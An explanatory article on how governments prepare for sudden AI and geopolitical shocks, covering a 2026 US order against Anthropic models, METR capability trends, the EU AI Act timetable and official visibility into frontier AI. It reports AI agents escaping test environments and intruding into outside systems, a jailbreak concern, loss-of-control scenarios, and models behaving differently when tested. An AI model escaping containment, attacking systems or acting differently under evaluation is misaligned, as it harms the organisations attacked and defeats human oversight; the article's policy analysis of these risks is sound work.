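# Government preparedness for combined AI and geopolitical shocks

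## What it means for a government to be prepared for an AI shock

Government preparedness for AI shocks is a state's ability to notice a sudden change caused by artificial intelligence, judge what it means and respond in time. The subject draws on emergency management, intelligence work and technology policy. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Private companies build nearly all of these systems, mostly in the United States and China, so governments have to prepare for systems that they don't build and can't fully observe.

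A dispute in June 2026 illustrates the difficulty, because officials in two countries had to respond within days of a model's release, on evidence that its maker disputed. On 9 June Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked or redirected sensitive questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. According to the company, as reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026), officials feared a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) and had described it only orally, and Anthropic's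 review of the demonstration found only small, known flaws. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company called the action disproportionate. In London Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, said that the pause had also hit British customers, and drew a lesson about technological sovereignty.

### Shock, preparedness, situational awareness

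A shock is a sudden event, of any size, that forces decisions faster than normal government procedure allows. If AI gradually eliminated clerical jobs over fifteen years, the harm might exceed that of any cyberattack, but it would not be a shock, because ministers could respond through the usual consultations, drafts and votes. A combined shock is an AI shock and a geopolitical shock that cause, worsen or coincide with each other. Suppose an AI agent breaks into one side's port systems during a naval stand-off, and neither government knows whether the other gave the order. The Fable 5 affair had a small element of this, since an American security decision that sorted users by nationality also became an issue between allies.

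Preparedness is the ability to notice a shock early, judge what it means and respond in time, whether or not anyone predicted when it would happen. Situational awareness is narrower. It is a government's up-to-date knowledge of what frontier AI can do, who has it and what is coming. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists situational awareness alongside two other capacities, policy agility (changing policy quickly when a risk appears) and incident response (containing the damage). A government can have one of these without the others. An agency that has excellent test results but no legal power to act on them is well informed but unprepared. If Anthropic's account is right, the US government had the opposite problem in June 2026, when it responded within three days but may have misjudged what it was responding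 to.

### Prediction, regulation and adoption

A government can prepare for an AI shock without knowing when it will come. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose exact nature and timing they do not know. It covers three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the company's employees see the danger but are stuck, partly because they do not know whom in government to contact. One remedy, which would be as useful in 2035 as in 2027, is a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency.

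The scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI could speed up its own development and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. Wasil and colleagues claim only that the assumptions are plausible, and they decline to argue for exact odds. Plausibility is enough to justify a hotline but not a large budget, because a finance ministry has to rank many plausible disasters. To do that, it must predict, at least roughly, which ones are more likely.

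Preparedness also differs from regulation in that it concerns what the government itself can do in an emergency, rather than what companies must do in normal times. CNAS relies on this distinction because its report addresses an administration that dislikes regulating AI. It argues that a government that can see risks early and has practised its response is less likely to panic and impose sweeping restrictions after an accident, and it draws a comparison with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set nuclear power back by decades. But preparedness and regulation can overlap. CNAS also wants the White House to plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and most people would consider a duty to report a form of regulation, even if its only purpose is to keep officials informed.

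Using a lot of AI does not make a government prepared. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the Trump administration launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, a portal that uses models from Google and xAI to answer the public's questions about federal services. A government could run many such portals without employing anyone who can tell whether a new model is dangerous. Adoption does help when it gives defenders good tools, but it also makes them dependent on those tools. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners, and the June order cut off their access along with everyone else's.

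### Two hard cases

A government is unprepared for an AI shock if its analysts forecast the event correctly but its ministries made no plan for it. On 22 June 2026, officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that cutting-edge AI was about to strengthen offensive hacking and that the matter was urgent, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). Four months later, there was a run of critical software vulnerabilities that became known as "Black October". Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes that month as the point at which the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. If that reading is right, the Five Eyes forecast was a good one. But the warning isn't evidence that the five governments were prepared,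 which depends on what they did in July, August and September.

A country that was surprised but coped counts as prepared only if it coped by using something it already had and could use again. If it escaped because its attackers blundered, it was merely lucky. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber responders were under strain during Black October, and takes this as a sign of the system working, with more people and resources going into patching the holes. That is a fair reading, since the responders and their routines existed before October, and private firms deserve as much credit for that as governments. But the strain also means that little capacity was left over, and a military crisis in the same fortnight would have needed some of the same people.

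### Who does the watching, and what Washington now calls it

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main Chinese counterparts are Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Three public bodies recur in any account of how governments follow them:

- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's team for testing frontier models. One of Moonshot's models, Kimi K3, broke out of a testing environment there in 2026, as reported by Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.
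- The US testing centre, a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models and deals with the companies on the government's behalf. It began as the AI Safety Institute and in 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that left its main role much as before, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
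- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

The American centre's latest name follows from a change in official vocabulary. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", so far as the law allows. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, attributes the order to branding at a time when 71% of respondents in one poll wanted stricter guardrails on AI. After the November midterms Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of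 ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) noted that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, which is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out the older technical usage, in which superintelligence is a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain. That stage lies beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, but it leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged, so both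 vocabularies will be in use for years. A foreign ministry reading an American statement about "super intelligence" cannot tell from the term whether it refers to a chatbot or to a machine that surpasses people in every domain.

### The argument for building capacity now

The case for preparing rests on four premises.

1. Frontier AI moves faster than policy.
2. Governments see only part of it.
3. Its effects on power between states can be large and sudden.
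4. A government cannot build the capacity to respond during the crisis itself.

If all four hold, governments should build that capacity now, before they know which shock is coming.

A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes AI as evolving far faster than the traditional policy cycle. It says technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, and the government relies on information those companies volunteer. It also argues against waiting for full evidence, because safeguards take time to develop. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American policy institute RAND, reports a common finding across its researchers' work on AGI: people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

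The best evidence so far about AI's effect on power between states is how governments behave. In autumn 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, took charge of a new AI task force in October, and STL.News (2026) reports that he told an interviewer "the risk of not being first is high". Both governments evidently believe that the lead matters, though they could be wrong about how much or how soon.

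The argument dates back to at least 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created through a defence act, found the government unprepared to defend the country against AI-enabled threats. The commission asked for a "state of military AI readiness" by 2025 and a technology council under the vice president, as The Hill reported in *US ‘unprepared’ to defend against new AI threats, report finds*. Near the end of 2025, CNAS still described the government as "playing catch-up". The two assessments are not directly comparable, because the commission, whose members included representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, treated defending against AI and adopting it as one problem and wanted much more spending on AI itself. Still, the government had not closed the gap despite nearly five years' notice.

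People who reject the conclusion, or want a different one, disagree with different parts of the argument. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 that targets one type of AI and so is much narrower than the federal term would now imply. A ban is consistent with all four premises, but it casts doubt on their underlying assumption that a government which has built its capacity could then cope. If some systems are beyond any response, the sensible course is to stop companies from building them.

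The Trump administration accepts more of the argument than its rhetoric suggests. In its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House boasts of refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and then concedes that advanced AI raises security questions that need coordinated action across agencies. The administration mostly disagrees with what others conclude from the government's incomplete knowledge of advanced AI. It has preferred to let companies supply the missing knowledge and controls voluntarily, as six agreed to do in a September accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no statute enforces it. The best argument for this approach is that compulsion could slow the United States, whose lead in AI the administration considers the main protection.

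No organised camp denies that capacity takes time to build, but Black October counts against the strongest version of that claim, because people and money did move once the trouble had started. Governments can shift money and attention in a week, but they cannot train an evaluator, pass a statute or negotiate access to a company's unreleased model that quickly. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only tasks like these.

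The deepest disagreement comes from those who regard AI as a normal technology, a view that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They accept that models improve quickly but argue that the effects arrive more slowly, because firms, armies and ministries take years to reorganise around a new tool. On that view, large, sudden shifts of power between states are unlikely. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience as the general answer to AI risk, which overlaps a good deal with preparedness. Even on their assumptions, a hotline or a rehearsed response plan is cheap enough to be worth having. Larger measures, such as a large standing corps of testers or emergency powers over private companies, are much harder to justify unless the effects of AI arrive as fast as the models improve.

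## How fast AI advances and how fast governments act

How much a government should spend on preparing for AI shocks depends partly on how quickly AI changes and how quickly the government can act. If AI's effects closely follow each new model, a parliament that takes two years to pass a bill will regulate systems that companies have already replaced. Testers can measure how fast models improve, though not very precisely. The speed of government varies far more, because it depends on the instrument used. The American order against Fable 5 came within three days, whereas the European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing it against general-purpose models.

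### The pacing problem and two dilemmas

Legal scholars speak of a "pacing problem" when law changes more slowly than technology. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to revise a rule, and courts have to wait for a case and then its appeals. In the meantime, some new activities fall under old rules that suit them badly, and others under no rules at all. Even if officials knew exactly what a technology would do, they would still have to go through these procedures. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up because they feared it might destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

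The Collingridge dilemma, which the technology policy scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is about knowledge as well as speed. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A faster legislature would still face this dilemma because it would have to decide before it knew enough.

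The more recent term "evidence dilemma" comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to harm. This overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, but he was worried about entrenchment, when a society has built so much around a technology that changing it becomes very expensive. The evidence dilemma would remain even if AI stayed easy to change, because people could be harmed while officials waited for studies.

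Quicker procedures would ease the pacing problem, and more research would ease the evidence dilemma. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate mistakes, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite his dilemma tend to neglect this advice. A ministry that can switch between AI suppliers is following it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder case because nobody can recall them after release, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

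Governments struggled to keep up with new technologies before AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, says environmental regulators have often had to respond to products and processes already in use. Technology assessments, environmental impact assessments and similar formal efforts rarely gave regulators the advance knowledge they wanted, and sometimes turned into paperwork. The article attributes much of this to the harms of innovation, which tend to be delayed and spread over many people. That explanation does not depend on how fast a technology improves, so some of the delay in AI policy would probably remain even if models stopped improving.

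### How fast the models improve

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them to learn how long they take people. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is one half. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

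In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, a roughly 90-fold increase in 32 months. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. It doubled every 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024.

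The choice of tasks explains part of the apparent acceleration. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old set of 170 tasks and 131 days on its new set of 228, although the models were largely the same. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's figure. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, a possible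 bias that the reanalysis did not test.

Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly half of the doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 fell within that easier range. The later ones did not, which makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth.

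The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 167. Epoch estimates that scores have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Because the index rises by points, it has no doubling time, and readers can't convert it directly into METR's hours.

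Anthropic may be moving faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the index may exaggerate it because it covers work that is easy to check. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Epoch's public series shows no comparable jump, rising 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not released, which may explain some of the difference.

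### What a doubling time means for a law

If a measure doubles every *d* months, then over a process that takes *T* months it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). A law that takes 24 months leaves room for 24/7, or about 3.4, doublings at the slower of METR's rates, which is 11-fold growth. At a four-month doubling time there is room for six, which is 64-fold. The same calculation works for quicker and slower acts of government:

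| Process | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Fable 5, counted from its release | 3 days | 1% | 2% |
| Deadline for the president's science adviser to propose a new definition of AI | 60 days | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Delay of the EU's main high-risk duties | 16 months | 4.9-fold | 16-fold |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement against general-purpose models | 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

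If a model had a horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR considered its January tasks able to measure reliably, 11-fold growth would give a successor that could manage tasks that take a person about a month of work. With 64-fold growth, it could manage tasks of around six months. Ministers could also use the formula in reverse to decide how often to review a rule. To limit the horizon's growth to fourfold between reviews, they would need a review every 14 months at the slower rate and every eight months at the faster rate.

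A horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as useful or as dangerous, and the formula assumes a constant doubling time, which nobody can guarantee for the next two years. Epoch's index suggests a less dramatic change over the same period. At 14 points a year, it would rise 28 points in 24 months, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is still a large change for a law to accommodate. A bill that a minister commissioned with GPT-4 in mind would have taken effect when GPT-5 was already available.

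### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the work of Bengio and colleagues. By then 63 months had passed since the proposal, enough for nine doublings at the seven-month rate, or roughly 500-fold growth.

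The Act's strictest rules for users and sellers of AI cover "high-risk" purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. These rules were also due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, in force since July, delayed most of them until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

The delay looks like a plain case of the pacing problem, but it also did some good. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it within 18 months, ChatGPT would have arrived just after the vote, and the new law would have had no specific rules for the most important kind of AI. The slow negotiation let legislators see the technology before they finished, so they avoided the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which regulators must act before they can know a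 technology's effects.

Numerical thresholds in a law also go out of date faster than duties such as reporting serious incidents, which make as much sense for a model of 2030 as for one of 2024. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 25-fold in two years, and a threshold that at first covered only a handful of models soon covers many that are far behind the frontier. The legislators expected this and solved part of the pacing problem by allowing the Commission to change the number without a new act.

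Delegation helps less in an emergency that needs agreement between national governments. Negele and colleagues argue that the EU's reliance on consensus slows its responses to geopolitical crises, and defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure remain largely under national control. A combined shock would involve all of these at once.

### How forecasts have fared

Slow lawmaking would matter less if governments could see far enough ahead to start early, but their record of forecasting is mixed. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026. The official expectation had moved 24 years closer in about five years, which is less than the budget's seven-year term.

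Experts have tended to underestimate how well AI will perform on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These results do not show that the panel is wrong about AGI. When the institute asked in spring 2026 when AGI would arrive if it arrives this century, the experts' median answer was 2050. Its definition of AGI was demanding, requiring systems to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

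Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have meanwhile pushed back their dates for general AI. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Over the same period, models have beaten expectations on tests. These trends could both make sense if models improve fastest at work with a clearly right answer and more slowly at other work.

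METR's latest results support that reading. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model very effectively where a computer can check the answer, but they have no such easy signal for whether a research direction is worth pursuing. On this evidence, von der Leyen's date of 2026 was too early for reasoning in general, though 2050 now looks much too late for mathematics and code.

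A cabinet that follows AI through product launches will do worse than one that follows trends. Negele and colleagues note that GPT-5 was in line with the trend on several widely used benchmarks, although its release disappointed many commentators and some declared that progress had stalled. They add that a series of smaller releases had made its improvement over GPT-4 harder to see. They put AGI between 2030 and 2040, possibly earlier, as a plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast.

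### The gap between capability and use

All these measures describe what models can do in a test, but AI affects society only through what people do with it. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to one US Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If adoption kept growing at that rate, it would take about 28 months to double. Using that doubling time in the formula, the number of firms affected by a 24-month law would grow less than twofold, instead of 11-fold or 64-fold. For a law on something like recruitment software, the number of employers who use the software matters more than the length of the longest task a model can complete.

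The comparison is limited because a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or lets one department use a chatbot. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Governments in countries with low use may have years to learn from other countries' experience before they face the same problems.

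Firms that use AI often get worse results than the tests suggest. METR notes that its own test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that a two-hour task is one a newcomer without background knowledge could finish in two hours. An experienced employee might finish it faster. Success at 50% is also a low standard for most jobs. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, estimated that agents could reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, when METR's 50% horizons for the best models were already several hours.

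Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the METR trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work, and finds that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. It also fell far behind *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid AI progress. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures of the same quality. His findings and METR's study of Anthropic may both be right, since they cover different companies.

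Even at Anthropic, a capable AI tool can speed up the organisation much less than it speeds up individual employees. In informal polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the company as a whole had sped up by a factor of about two. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the experiments, meetings and computing queues that the work depends on. A ministry or a hospital has more such obstacles than an AI company does.

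Slow adoption also gives institutions time to adapt, which is the most persuasive argument against hurrying. Courts can apply existing law on fraud, negligence and discrimination to the first disputes about AI. Regulators can observe a few early adopters' mistakes while the damage is small, and insurers and professional bodies can base standards on real claims. By the time a use is common, a government has seen what goes wrong and can write a better law than it could have when the model was released. The late addition of general-purpose models to the AI Act is an example. A government that legislated every time a benchmark score rose would spend much of its time on harms that never occurred.

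### Where slow adoption does not help

The argument holds for harms that grow with the number of users, but not for harms that a few users can cause. One capable group of hackers can disable a port's computers whether 2% or 22% of firms use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Black October came only about four months after the Five Eyes warning, so a law that took 24 months would not have helped.

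Unreliability matters less to an attacker, too. A hospital can't use a system that fails half the time, but a hacker who loses little by failing can try again. How much retrying helps depends on why the system fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks about as long as its horizon: it always succeeded on a third of them, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If it had an even chance on each attempt at that last group, five attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, well short of the 97% that five independent coin tosses would suggest. An attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into can do better by moving on to an easier target. Naam's doubts still apply, since a real intrusion is messier than a test. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

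Slow adoption may even favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one working tool, while defenders need thousands of firms, councils and hospitals to install patches and learn new routines. If those organisations adopt AI at the pace shown in the Census figures, they will also be slow to benefit from it in defence. Low adoption in this field should reassure ministers only if they know that it is equally low among potential attackers.

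AI research is the other exception, because the companies that build the models can use them before anyone else adopts them. Infobae reports that METR, with much uncertainty, attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI. It also reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. If the acceleration continues, the doubling times in the table are too long, and the change will happen inside a company before it appears in any adoption figures.

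## What governments can and cannot see of frontier AI

If AI speeds up research inside a company, the company will know before any government does. Officials struggle to find out which models companies have built but not released, how fast company research is going, how well test scores reflect what a model can do, and how advanced rival countries' AI is. Companies know about their own models and research but have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so a law or a good relationship with them can help. Rival countries also hide their progress. Even the companies don't fully know what a test score means, and only better tests will change that.

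CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the American government knew more about many earlier technologies because it had paid for the research or taken part in it. It has done little of either with frontier AI, so it has to ask developers for information.

### Models in use before the public hears of them

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff use a model for practical work, whether or not the company ever releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places this stage between research, when staff train and test a model in sealed-off computer environments, and external deployment, when outsiders use it. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI runs these reviews itself, and the two bodies that may look over its decisions, an advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, belong to the same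 organisation. In 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That was cautious, but a foreign intelligence service could still have tried to steal the model.

Governments sometimes get a little notice of new AI capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complex software vulnerabilities and help to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about security before the release. But Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks only on the day of the announcement, when hackers could also learn from the news what AI could now do.

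Unreleased models can also do harm themselves. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes two cases from that summer. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models got out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests went back to April, so some intrusions may have gone unreported for months.

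According to CSET, companies keep such information private because they don't want competitors to know what their models can do and they worry that admitting to harm would damage their reputation. The government may also want temporary secrecy so it can prepare a defence before attackers learn what is possible. CSET warns that too much official secrecy could make other countries suspicious, and sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information.

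### Research progress inside companies

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that is right, it is one of the most important figures for a government trying to judge how fast AI will change, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Checking it would require access to the company's internal projects and agreement on what "leads" means, since people still supervised the work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrated Claude's role equally in both months, the 26% would be too high but most of the rise would be real. Part of the rise could also come from a change in how staff recorded their work between February and August.

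METR's study of Anthropic produced better evidence, but a minister who reads the published report will see the conclusion without most of the evidence for it, because Anthropic cut that material.

Companies reasonably object that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The details of how a company trains its models are worth billions, and a rival could copy some of them from a single well-informed memo. But a government doesn't need those details to check a figure like Anthropic's. It could ask every developer to use the same definition, and an outside auditor could re-rate a random sample of projects and report only the result. A common definition would also make it harder for companies to choose the measure that suits them. They have reason to exaggerate how much AI speeds up their research when they are raising money, and to understate it when they fear regulation.

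### What a test score is worth

METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, no longer works well for the best models. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours" and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If a model completes nearly everything, including most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours would look much the same, so an official who relied on the measure to spot a sudden jump could miss one at the frontier. METR can't fix this quickly, because somebody has to write tasks that take a person a week or more and find out how long they really take.

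A high score may also partly reflect memory, because companies train models on enormous amounts of text that can include published tests. One solution is for governments to keep their own tests secret. The American testing centre, CAISSI, worked with the data company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale made sure that models had never seen the questions. It tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but a correct answer is much less than the help a beginner would need to make a weapon in a laboratory. Scale also has a commercial interest in persuading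 governments that they need their own tests.

Tests of AI agents can also miss mistakes if they check only the outcome. Sayash Kapoor, who co-developed the "normal technology" view of AI, gives the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will notice only by reading through all the steps. He said in November 2026 that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

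Officials learn more about a model's dangerous abilities when it succeeds at a test than when it fails. If testers get a model to break into a simulated network, it can do at least that much in those conditions. If they don't, the model may be incapable, or the testers may have had too little time or used the wrong method.

Even sound test results are of little use to officials who cannot interpret them. In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Some of the people responsible for judging frontier AI were evidently using older tools than ordinary subscribers. He also ordered a training course to keep them up to date. Training would help, but testers could also make results easier to interpret by always including a comparison.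 A minister can do little with a score of 67% without knowing how well a chemist, or an untrained person with a search engine, does on the same questions.

### Testing with the companies' consent

In voluntary pre-release testing, a company gives government testers access to a nearly finished model. The testers run their own tasks on it, tell the company what they found and sometimes publish the results. CAISI has agreements of this kind with the leading developers. In May 2026, several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

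Government testers can run evaluations that a company could not lawfully write alone. CSET describes some that use classified data to assess whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and work by the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons to test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. But testers see only the models that a company submits, usually close to release, and may learn nothing about earlier versions that its staff have used for months.

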